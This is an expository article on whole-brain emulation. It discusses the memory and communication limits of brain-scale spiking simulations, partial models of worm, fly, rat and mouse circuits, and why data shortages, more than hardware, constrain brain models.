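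A chip reaches its rated speed only if it always has data ready to process. Carlsmith assumes throughout that it does, but this is rarely true in brain simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammalian brain are now memory capacity and the connections between chips.

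## Why memory and communication limit brain-sized simulations

A simulation published in September 2026 had as many neurons as a human brain but used only about 1 percent of its computer's capacity for arithmetic. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes this simulation of 86 billion LIF neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes, each with its own processors and memory. Together these nodes can perform about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the program sustained 2.4 × 10^16. The gap is large mainly because a spiking simulation does very little arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory or receives from another node.

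### One time step

The program first divides the neurons among the nodes. It then repeats three stages for every time step, which is 0.1 milliseconds long in many simulations.

In the first stage, each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and records which ones fired. Computers do this efficiently because the voltages are adjacent in memory and each processor can work without data from the others.

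The processors then exchange spikes. A neuron's targets may lie all over the brain, so its processor has to send messages to many others. On LineShine, about 295,000 copies of the program ran in parallel, and each had to send messages to an average of 19,000 others. The messages averaged only 357 bytes because few neurons fire in any one step. A network link approaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages would use about 4.4 percent of its capacity.

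Finally, each processor delivers the spikes it has received. It looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds each synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's input. This takes one addition per synapse, but the receiving neurons' data is scattered across memory, and fetching it can take much longer than the addition. Parts of the program that run at the same time, called threads, can also interfere with one another. If two threads both read an input of 5, add 1 and write back 6, one spike is lost, because the total should be 7. Programmers can prevent this by making threads take turns, which slows them down. Feng and colleagues instead assigned each neuron to a single thread and let only that thread change its input.

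*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a simulation of 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, on a Japanese supercomputer with 82,944 nodes. The computer took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity. It spent 150 seconds updating neurons, 225 calculating synaptic inputs and 202 exchanging spikes. Even if the neuron updates had taken no time, the simulation would have been more than 400 times slower than the brain.

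### Memory for 100 trillion synapses

A program that stores 4 bytes for each of 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range for a human brain, needs 400 terabytes for the synapses. A large current accelerator, such as Nvidia's B300, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 1,400 of them to store the synapses, not counting the memory needed for voltages.

A synapse's weight takes four bytes to store at ordinary precision. The program also has to store which neuron the synapse connects to, and giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits, or nearly 5 more bytes. That number can be shorter if each synapse is stored on the same processor as its receiving neuron, because it then has to distinguish only the neurons on that processor. The program also has to store the synapse's delay and, if its weight changes with learning, some record of recent activity.

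Actual simulations therefore need more than 4 bytes per synapse. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) put 2.53 billion synapses on each graphics chip (GPU). Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory for the synapses and everything else, or about 25 bytes per synapse. LineShine needed at least 4,608 nodes to hold the whole-brain model, with a combined memory of about 27 bytes per synapse. At 25 bytes per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill about 8,700 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, and 10^15 would fill about 87,000.

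A program can save memory by recalculating synapses instead of storing them. In many models, a random number generator chooses each neuron's targets, weights and delays. A generator that starts from the same number, called a seed, always produces the same sequence. The program can therefore discard a neuron's synapses, keep the information needed to work out the seed, and generate the same synapses again whenever the neuron fires. In a test on 144 LineShine nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original.

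The method works only if the synapses never change and a short rule can generate them. Feng and colleagues used fixed synapses, explaining that there was too little biological evidence to set the rules of plasticity across a whole brain. The weight of a synapse that learns depends on its history, so the program has to store that weight. The program also has to store the wiring of a particular brain, mapped synapse by synapse, because a random number generator can't reproduce it. Their method therefore does little to reduce the memory needed to emulate a particular person who can still learn.

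### The memory wall

Computers' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their ability to move data, a trend engineers call the memory wall. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami and colleagues estimated that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew about threefold every two years, while the rate at which processors can read memory grew 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic became about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and connections 29 times.

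A LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion operations per second and read about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory. The node could perform 60 operations in the time it takes to read one 4-byte weight, but delivering a spike requires only one addition. A program that only delivered spikes would therefore use at most about 1.7 percent of the node's arithmetic capacity, even if it never waited for a message. The whole-brain run achieved 1.1 percent. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the run also updated neurons and exchanged spikes, but they show why such a low percentage doesn't imply a badly written program.

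More detailed neurons change this balance because they need more arithmetic for each spike. In 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, or about 60 neurons per node, compared with 4.7 million per node on LineShine. LineShine's nodes are much faster, but most of the difference comes from the neuron model. Golosio and colleagues draw the same contrast. For large networks of point neurons, they identify the exchange of spikes between nodes as the main bottleneck, while models with many compartments have far more equations to solve.

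### The deadline set by the shortest delay

A spike takes time to travel along an axon and cross a synapse, so modellers give every connection a delay. If the shortest delay between neurons on different processors is 1 millisecond, each processor can simulate 1 millisecond of activity independently, because no spike can affect another processor sooner. The processors then have to exchange spikes before any of them can continue.

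To keep pace with a brain, the computer has to complete each round of calculation and exchange within the shortest delay. A delay of 1 millisecond requires 1,000 rounds per second, and a delay of 0.1 milliseconds requires 10,000. On LineShine, a message takes about 1.07 microseconds to cross one network link, so fewer than 100 crossings in a row would fit in a 0.1-millisecond round, even if calculation took no time. The cerebellum simulation averaged 58 milliseconds per 0.1-millisecond step, including about 20 milliseconds for exchanging spikes.

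Every round also lasts until its slowest processor finishes, so small differences in how much the neurons on each chip fire can delay the entire machine. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) used 14,012 GPUs in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* and found that the slowest one determined the total time.

Adding processors shortens the calculation, because each has fewer neurons to update, but it doesn't shorten the exchange of spikes in the same way. When Feng and colleagues doubled the number of nodes simulating half a brain from 9,216 to 18,432, the simulation became only about 1.5 times faster, because there was no longer enough calculation to keep the processors busy while messages travelled. Yamaura and colleagues enlarged the model along with the machine, but the time spent exchanging spikes still rose from 48 seconds on 40,000 nodes to 202 seconds on 82,944. They suspected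 that neighbouring pieces of the model had ended up on distant nodes, and that waiting for slow nodes matters more in a larger machine.

Most connections have delays much longer than the shortest one, which gives a program extra time to deliver their spikes. In the LineShine model, delays ranged from 1 to 354 steps and averaged 76. The program sends the urgent spikes first, then uses spare network capacity to send others before they are due. It also combines messages travelling in the same direction. With these methods, the simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software.

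Real-time simulation is easier for smaller networks with mostly local connections. Yamaura and colleagues report that an earlier model of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, ran in real time on 1,024 specialised processors. They expected Fugaku, with 100 times the computing capability of the K computer, to run the human-sized model in real time. That seems optimistic, since a hundredfold speed-up would leave the simulation almost six times too slow, and faster arithmetic would do little to speed up the exchange of spikes.

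### The largest runs

In 2013, researchers used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion randomly chosen connections, according to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute that operated the machine, quoted the physicist Markus Diesmann as saying that exascale computers (10^18 FLOP/s) would be able to simulate the whole brain at the level of individual neurons and synapses. He hoped they would be available within a decade.

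The table shows several of the runs with a published speed.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Seconds to simulate one second | How the modellers chose connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical network | 1.51 billion | 16.8 trillion | K computer | about 800 | At random |
| Human-sized cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer | 578 | At random, within anatomical rules |
| Human-sized brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | From brain scans |
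| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 | From anatomical data |

Neuron count alone is a poor measure of how demanding a simulation is. The cerebellum model has 45 times as many neurons as the cortical network but only a third as many synapses, because it has about 80 synapses per neuron, compared with 11,000 per neuron in the cortical network.

The human-sized brain in the table is the Fudan University model with too few synapses per neuron. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes the platform behind it. The modellers divided the brain into voxels, the small cubes that a scanner records, and estimated its structure from magnetic resonance imaging and other scans. They used LIF neurons and four types of synapse. Memory limited each GPU to 61.3 million neurons, and Golosio and colleagues note that the program does not store individual synapses. Each simulated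 second took 65 seconds to run at an average firing rate of 7 spikes per second. Zanichelli and colleagues give 118.8 seconds for 30 spikes per second.

Such slowdowns are a serious obstacle to studying learning. Yamaura and colleagues point out that a minute of cerebellar activity takes almost ten hours to simulate, while the motor learning they want to study takes at least several hours and sometimes days. Simulating one hour of that learning would take 24 days. Even a simulation running 65 times slower than real time would take 1,300 years to give a simulated brain 20 years of experience.

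Feng and colleagues came closest to what Diesmann predicted, using an exascale machine and about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model. They report that the calculation took about 2,900 seconds but not how much brain activity it simulated, so readers can't calculate the slowdown from their paper.

Golosio and colleagues wanted to store every synapse individually. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Each neuron received 11,250 randomly chosen connections. The computing centre's rules prevented larger runs, so they estimated the memory that bigger networks would need. They ran four copies of the program, each of which built only its own share of a much larger network and simulated no activity. From these tests they project that JUPITER, an exascale computer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, could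 hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in the human cortex.

The paper shows only that such a network should fit into JUPITER's memory. This gives little indication of how fast it would run, because the tests of larger networks left out the exchange of spikes. Tangermann goes further in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, an article for the news site Futurism, where he writes that the team had shown that such a network could be "scaled up and run on JUPITER". He later discusses what the simulation could offer once it is running, which suggests that it was not running yet.

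He also cites Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who told *New Scientist* that even if researchers can make simulations "of the size of a brain", they can't make simulations of the brain. Nowotny knows the engineering well, having worked with James Knight on an earlier method of regenerating synapses instead of storing them.

In the LineShine model, for example, Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each voxel and how strongly to connect one voxel to another. They chose which individual neurons to connect at random, so the model has roughly the right number of cells in each region but not the wiring of any actual brain. To compare normal activity with epilepsy, they published spikes from 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million. The run is good evidence that a computer can handle a network of this size, but a faster computer would not supply the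 missing biological data.

### Event-driven computing and neuromorphic chips

Carlsmith's estimate assumed that a program could ignore a synapse between spikes. This approach, called event-driven computing, also reduces how much data the program reads from memory. With 10^14 synapses at 4 bytes each, reading every weight once per millisecond would require 4 × 10^17 bytes per second. That is 2.7 times what the fastest memory in all 18,432 LineShine nodes can supply. If each synapse receives one spike per second and the program reads a weight only when a spike arrives, the total falls by a factor of 1,000. The actual saving is smaller because the program has to read from scattered locations in memory instead of reading in order.

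Most large simulations already deliver spikes to synapses in this way, but event-driven updates rarely help with the neurons. In the random network on Leonardo, each neuron had 11,250 inputs, each firing about 8 times per second, so it received about 90,000 spikes per second, or nine in every 0.1-millisecond step. Updating a neuron only when a spike arrived would still mean updating it at practically every step.

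Much of the Fudan model's computing time seems not to depend on spikes. Between the two measurements, its firing rate rose more than fourfold, from 7 to 30 spikes per second, but its computing time less than doubled. If computing time increases linearly with firing rate, about 49 of the original 65 seconds did not depend on spikes, so the model would have run about 49 times slower than real time even with no neurons firing.

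Yamaura and colleagues found much the same when they reduced the input to their cerebellum model on 1,024 nodes. With fewer spikes to send, the share of time spent on communication fell from 11 percent to less than 1 percent. But simulating one second still took 403 seconds, down from 416, because calculations for neurons and synapses took up nearly all the remaining time.

Neuromorphic chips build the event-driven approach into hardware. They place small amounts of memory beside many simple processors, so weights travel only a short distance, and they send spikes as short messages over a network designed for them. Parts of a chip that receive no spikes use little energy. Intel announced one of the largest such systems, Hala Point, in 2024. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case about the size of a microwave oven and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can hold 1.15 billion neurons and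 128 billion synapses, and run that many neurons 20 times faster than a brain.

By Intel's figures, 75 Hala Point systems would provide enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 780 to provide 10^14 synapses. Those would use about 2 megawatts, compared with 30 for El Capitan, but that is still 100,000 times what the brain uses. The estimate leaves out communication between the systems. Within Hala Point, Intel says the connections between processor cores can carry a total of 3.5 petabytes per second, but those between chips can carry only 5 terabytes per second, 700 times less. Neuromorphic hardware therefore works best when most spikes stay on the chip where they began, and simulating a brain with many long-range connections would lose part of that advantage.

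The advantage also shrinks as activity increases. If every unit sends a signal at every step, as in most artificial neural networks, there are no inactive units to skip, and an ordinary GPU that reads its weights in order is likely to be faster. Biological mechanisms that act continuously, such as gap junctions and learning rules that track the voltage, cause the same problem. Adding them to a model could make it more faithful to the brain but remove much of the reason for running it on an event-driven chip.

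## What partial simulations show about emulating a whole brain

A model of a worm's nervous system runs on a home computer, and a model of a fly's brain fits on a single graphics chip. Memory and communication between processors hardly limit models this small, yet nobody has built one that does everything the animal does.

Existing models are partial in two ways. Some include nearly every neuron in a brain but describe each with one voltage and a few constants, as the human-scale runs did. These models can show whether signals get from the senses to the muscles, but they may misrepresent the neurons along the way. Others include ion channels and branching dendrites but cover only a small block of tissue. They can get individual neurons right, but their makers have to invent the signals that would arrive from the rest of the brain.

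### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and, by the usual count, has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after about 15 years of work, which included tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. White's team found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The map combined data from several worms, and researchers have since mapped about ten individuals.

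OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to build a simulated worm from this map. Its model can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells. The modellers also lacked measurements for most ion channels and had to infer values from other species.

Zhao and colleagues' *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024) describes BAAIWorm, a simulation that closes this loop. It includes 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the sensory neurons receive input from the body's surroundings. When placed near an attractive chemical, the simulated worm zigzags towards it much as a real one does.

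But many of the model's settings come from fitting. Zhao and colleagues checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned parameters to the others by functional group. They then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together about as much as in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was off by about 0.28. The fitting didn't strictly require each synapse to match the neurotransmitter that the real one uses, so a connection that excites in the worm may inhibit in the model. The simulated worm moved forward less well when Zhao and colleagues removed the connections, which confirms that the model needs connections. Showing that it needs the worm's own wiring would require a comparison with wrongly wired versions.

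BAAIWorm reproduces only zigzag crawling. Real worms also enter sleep-like states, learn to avoid smells that accompanied something harmful, and search for lost food, first nearby and then farther away. No model yet covers this range, partly because the wiring diagram doesn't show how signals spread. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons with light while recording activity across the worm's head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

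Recordings are also too sparse to supply the missing parameters. One of the largest datasets covers about 150 head neurons, sampled 1.7 times a second for 16 minutes per worm. Electrodes sample much faster but can record only one or a few cells at a time, in an immobilised, dissected worm. Combining data from different worms introduces errors, since up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

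Simeon and colleagues (2024) tried to do without biological detail by training artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's next activity from its past activity. The predictions remained accurate for about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that accurate predictions for about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, based on how errors fell as data increased.

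### One fitted number for a fly's brain

The FlyWire Consortium completed the first connectome of an adult female fruit fly in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation in about the simplest way possible. Its 127,400 or so neurons are all LIF neurons with the same threshold, resting voltage and time constant. The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

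w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i in the connectome. The sign s_j is +1 if the neurotransmitter that j probably uses excites other cells, and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single constant for the whole brain. A neuron that makes 30 synapses on a target therefore affects it three times as strongly as one that makes 10.

Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, W. They made the neurons that taste sugar fire 100 times a second, and adjusted W until a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts reached about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mainly on feeding and on cleaning the antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. One new finding was that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits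 feeding. W had already been set from a single response, so the model could not be adjusted to fit these results. They are therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram contains a lot of information about function.

The tests mostly concerned reflex-like behaviours, in which fairly direct pathways link a sense to a muscle. Differences between individual neurons may matter less in these behaviours than in a decision that takes time. The model's neurons also stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real ones fire spontaneously. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no visible effect, so the model can't show effects that depend on reducing ongoing activity. It also lacks gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters. As of 2025, nobody had simulated a fly brain with normal spontaneous activity throughout.

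Fitting more than one number can make up for some of the information missing from the connectome. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons. Jakob Macke, a member of the team, told Michigan Public (2024) that the connectome shows how information could flow from A to B, but not which route it takes. To find the route, the team assumed that the circuit's function is to detect motion. They then adjusted the unknown quantities, such as the time constants and synapse strengths of each cell type, by training the model until it could identify the direction and speed of movement in film clips.

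The trained model reproduced properties that experimenters had found in real flies, including which cells respond to light or dark edges and which direction of motion each type prefers. In a control test, its performance depended strongly on having the correct wiring and the correct excitatory and inhibitory signs. *Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly*, a NeurIPS talk abstract, describes the method as predicting activity in a living brain using only connectivity measured in a dead one. The method did use anatomical measurements and no activity recordings, but its predictions also relied heavily on the assumption about the circuit's purpose. It would be harder to name a single task for most regions of a human brain.

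### Virtual flies that walk and play games

A newer connectome, of a male fly, covers about 166,000 neurons and includes both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Modellers can now, in principle, follow a signal from the eyes to the nerves that move the legs, which they couldn't do with a connectome of the brain alone.

In September 2026, programmers began connecting this map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project in which each frame of the game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, two dopamine cells are stimulated as reinforcement. Another programmer used the fly data to play Super Mario 64, and Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

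The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind such demonstrations. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concludes that most of those whose code he found don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration, which used the rhythm game Beat Saber, was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others, according to its creator, so it made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial networks. Mineault argues that the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an open research problem and says that nobody has uploaded a fly.

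*The digital sphinx* shows how far training can compensate for the wrong brain. Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a simulation based on the worm's connectome to a physical model of a fly's body. They then trained an artificial network to convert the worm neurons' activity into leg movements, and the hybrid learned to walk like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the skill can't have come from the worm's wiring. The journal eLife concluded in its assessment that plausible output does not by itself imply a biologically meaningful simulation. The reviewers called the paper an important counterpoint to sensationalism, but objected that it oversold how complete existing connectomes are.

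The same question applies to a 2026 announcement by the company Eon Systems, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Eon combined the model by Shiu and colleagues with NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body, and with research on how brain networks coordinate body parts. An earlier version of NeuroMechFly had already learned to walk without a simulation of the fly's whole brain. A virtual fly's gait may therefore come from the body's controller, while the brain model only signals when to start or turn. Scrambling the connectome, or replacing it with a worm's, and then retraining the controller would show how much the fly's wiring contributes.

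The announcement also gives the original brain model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour as 95 percent, higher than the 91 percent for all 164 predictions. Philip Shiu works for Eon, and a paper he wrote with Zanichelli and others discloses that he owns shares in the company. This doesn't affect the experiments on living flies, but independent tests would make the claims about the embodied version more credible.

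### A block of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland took the opposite approach and modelled a small piece of brain in great detail. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram et al., 2015) describes a model of about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat. The model neurons had realistic branches, many compartments and ion channels, and belonged to 207 types. About 37 million synapses connected them.

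No connectome of this tissue existed, so the project's modellers had to infer the wiring. They placed neurons of the right types at the right densities and found where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. They then removed most of these candidate synapses so that the rest matched measured statistics, such as the average number of synapses between two connected cells.

Markram and colleagues reported that the model reproduced a range of laboratory experiments without further tuning. Some neurons fired in step with their neighbours and others fired independently, as in living animals. Raising the simulated calcium concentration switched the network sharply from irregular activity to most cells firing together. This suggested that slices of brain in a dish behave differently from the intact brain partly because experimenters often bathe them in more calcium than the living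 brain contains.

Critics doubted whether this amounted to a reconstruction. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, whom Zanichelli and colleagues cite, argued in 2021 that the method produces possible connectomes that are only statistically realistic. Even if the model matches experiments, its mechanism may be wrong, because another combination of channels and synapses might match them too. The 2015 model also left out glia, gap junctions and long-term learning, and it performed no task in which failure would reveal a mistake.

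The project defended its model as a first draft. Nobody could measure every neuron in even a small block of cortex, but Markram and colleagues argued that they didn't need to, because sparse measurements constrain one another. Relatively few wiring patterns fit the known density of cells, the shapes of their branches and the number of synapses per connection. Researchers can also use such a model to make predictions, and correct it with new data. Christof Koch and Michael Buice, in *A Biological Imitation Game* (2015), called the project's model the most complete simulation of a piece of brain tissue to date. They proposed testing such models by asking whether an experimenter with a given set of instruments could tell the simulation from the real tissue.

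By 2024, the project had enlarged the model to 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The model recreated five laboratory experiments, but the modellers had used two of them to calibrate it, so only the other three were independent tests. Some data came from adult animals or from mice, and the modellers had to assume that these data applied to young rats.

The defence holds for cell counts and average connection rates but is weaker for which neurons connect to which. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) reports that neurons joined by synapses tended to respond to more similar images than neurons whose branches ran close together without connecting. A rule based only on shape and distance can't reproduce this preference, which may matter a great deal for what the circuit computes.

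### Predicting the mouse's visual cortex without copying it

Ding and colleagues could make this comparison because the MICrONS consortium had recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same cubic millimetre with an electron microscope. The volume holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses.

In a companion study, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang and colleagues used the recordings without the wiring. They trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of activity recorded from about 67,000 neurons while mice watched films. One part of the network uses the position of the pupil to work out what image reaches the retina. Another tracks behaviour such as running, and a shared core turns their outputs into general features of visual processing. A final layer combines these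 features to predict each recorded neuron's activity.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on eight mice and then kept it fixed for new mice, fitting only the parts specific to each animal. These models predicted activity more accurately than networks trained from scratch on one mouse. They also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in the training data, and the simulated neurons responded most strongly to much the same orientations and positions as the real ones. By these measures, the network probably predicts the activity of a mouse's visual neurons better than any detailed model of the tissue does.

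Nothing inside the network corresponds to a particular synapse or ion channel, so it is strictly a simulation rather than an emulation. It can't show what would happen if a drug blocked one type of receptor or a group of inhibitory cells died, unless someone trained it on recordings of those cases. It also needs recordings of the neurons it predicts, and current methods can record only about a million of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at once, mostly near the surface of the cortex.

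Ding and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used the trained network to measure how similarly pairs of neurons responded, then compared those similarities with the anatomy. The network gave them a precise description of function that the wiring had to account for, but it did not explain the wiring itself.

### Missing inputs at the edges

Cutting a block out of the brain severs connections. Suppose a block of cortex measures 1 by 1 millimetre and spans the cortex's full depth, and its neurons receive local connections from up to 0.3 millimetres away. Only cells at least 0.3 millimetres from all four sides keep all their local inputs. These cells occupy the middle 0.4 by 0.4 millimetres, or 16 percent of the block. All the cells in the block lose their inputs from distant regions.

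Blue Brain's 2015 model had about 1,200 synapses per neuron, and its much larger 2024 model had about 3,400. Part of the increase probably comes from connections that the smaller model left out. Even in the larger model, the modellers had to replace excitation from the rest of the brain with random currents injected into the cell bodies. These currents can supply the right average excitation, but they carry no information about what the animal sees or intends.

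An Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex shows how such substitutes can mislead. Billeh and colleagues (2020) surrounded about 52,000 detailed neurons with 179,000 point neurons to reduce errors at the boundary, and provided realistic input from the thalamus. The model matched average firing rates and the neurons' preferences for certain directions of movement. Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) then compared it with recordings of how current flows through the layers of the cortex, and found that it did not match them. They improved the match by changing connection weights and adding feedback from other areas of cortex.

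Some parts of a brain depend less on the rest. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of a larval zebrafish, including a circuit that holds the eyes steady after they move. A very simple model, based on the number of synapses between these cells, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position when tested against recordings from 20 other fish. The circuit does much of its work through connections among its own neurons, which the reconstruction included.

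A modeller can vary the substitutes for missing inputs to check how much a result depends on them. If a rhythm persists whether the outside input is strong or weak, steady or irregular, it probably comes from the tissue in the model. If it appears only at one level of noise, the modeller's choice of that level may have produced it.

### What shrinking a network preserves

A modeller can also keep every region but include fewer neurons or synapses. This avoids cut edges but changes the statistics of each neuron's input. If a neuron has K inputs, each with weight J and firing independently at rate ν, the mean and variance of its total input are proportional to

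mean: K J ν

variance: K J² ν

The table shows what happens when a modeller reduces the inputs from 10,000 to 1,000, with the original weight and firing rate set to 1.

| Change | Inputs | Weight | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Same weights | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weights raised 10-fold | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Weights raised 3.16-fold | 1,000 | 3.16 | 3,160 | 10,000 |

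No single weight restores both numbers. With the last option, a modeller can add a constant current to replace the missing mean, so the neurons fire at the right average rate. Many studies of reduced networks have made no further correction.

Van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2015) showed that this isn't enough to preserve how neurons' activity varies together. In *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping between Effective Connectivity and Correlations*, they studied networks that fire irregularly, as the cortex usually does. They defined effective connectivity as the influence one population's firing has on another's, which depends on the number of connections, their weights and the sensitivity of the receiving cells. Apart from special cases, each pattern of average correlations over time corresponds to one effective connectivity, so a reduced network has to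 preserve the effective connectivity to preserve the correlations.

To do so, the modeller raises the weights in proportion to the reduction in inputs, as in the third row of the table. This increases the variance from inside the network, so the modeller has to reduce the random input from outside to compensate, which works only until no outside variance is left. If outside input supplies 80 percent of the original variance and the network supplies 20 percent, the internal share can grow at most fivefold, so the modeller can remove at most four fifths of the connections.

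The Fudan model of the human brain could be tuned so that its average activity matched brain scans, but its correlations could still be wrong because it has too few synapses per neuron. When the number of synapses is reduced beyond a certain point, no choice of weights can restore both the average activity and the correlations, and only simulating the full number of synapses can fix this. This is a good reason to build brain-sized networks even while their wiring is random.

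### Different parameters, the same behaviour

A model with the right number of neurons and complete inputs can still behave correctly for the wrong reasons. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) demonstrated this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, using a small circuit in crabs and lobsters. Three groups of neurons in this circuit fire in turn to move muscles in the animal's stomach. Prinz and her colleagues simulated a three-neuron version with more than 20 million combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties. About 450,000, or 2 percent, produced a rhythm within the range they had measured in real lobsters. Some of these differed greatly from one another in their synapses and ion channels.

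Biologists call this degeneracy. Because of it, recordings of normal activity, however accurate, often can't identify a circuit's parameters. It also makes it risky to average measurements from different animals. Suppose a rhythm requires the product of two conductances to be 4. An animal with conductances of 1 and 4 has the rhythm, as does one with 4 and 1. A model with the average values, 2.5 and 2.5, has a product of 6.25 and doesn't produce the rhythm. Golowasch and colleagues found this kind of failure in a model neuron in 2002. Worm and rat models that combine measurements from many animals could fail in the same way.

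Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the stomach circuits of crabs and found that all of them kept their rhythm over a wide range of temperatures, but at higher temperatures the rhythms broke down differently in different animals. Two models that match the same recordings may likewise respond differently to a drug or the loss of a cell, so testing the real circuit under those conditions can show which model is wrong.

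Degeneracy also makes it easier to emulate a typical lobster circuit. If many combinations produce a healthy rhythm, a modeller doesn't have to find the exact values of any particular lobster. Copying an individual still requires its exact values, because individuals with the same everyday behaviour can react differently to illness, injury or unfamiliar conditions.

### Learning over time

Tests of these models usually last seconds or minutes. In ZAPBench, a standard benchmark for larval zebrafish, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from about 70,000 neurons and predicts the next 30 seconds. The Fudan simulation covered about five minutes of biological time, according to Schons. A model with fixed synapses can do well on such tests because an animal's brain changes little in that time.

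Over longer periods the model and the animal will diverge. A male fruit fly remembers being rejected by a female and courts differently afterwards, whereas the model by Shiu and colleagues would respond the same way after a thousand rejections. A connectome shows how past learning had left the synapses when the animal died. It doesn't contain the rules by which new experience would have changed them, and very different rules could have led to the same map.

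A fair test would give the animal and the model the same training and compare them days later. The data for this barely exist. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the longest recordings in every species they studied were at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life. In one of the longest studies of flies, the experimenters recorded only a small number of neurons for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, about 15 hours in total.

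### Why data is the main bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues think a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. The small animals are the best support for this view, because computers have been powerful enough to simulate their brains for years, but the models are still incomplete. The worm's wiring has been available for four decades, so most of the missing data must be about something other than wiring.

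The most serious gap is the shortage of wiring maps and activity recordings from the same animal. Researchers need both to learn how a synapse's appearance relates to its effect, and most of the few existing datasets lack information about receptors. Recordings of undisturbed activity leave a model's parameters uncertain because different values can produce the same activity, so researchers also need to stimulate and silence neurons.

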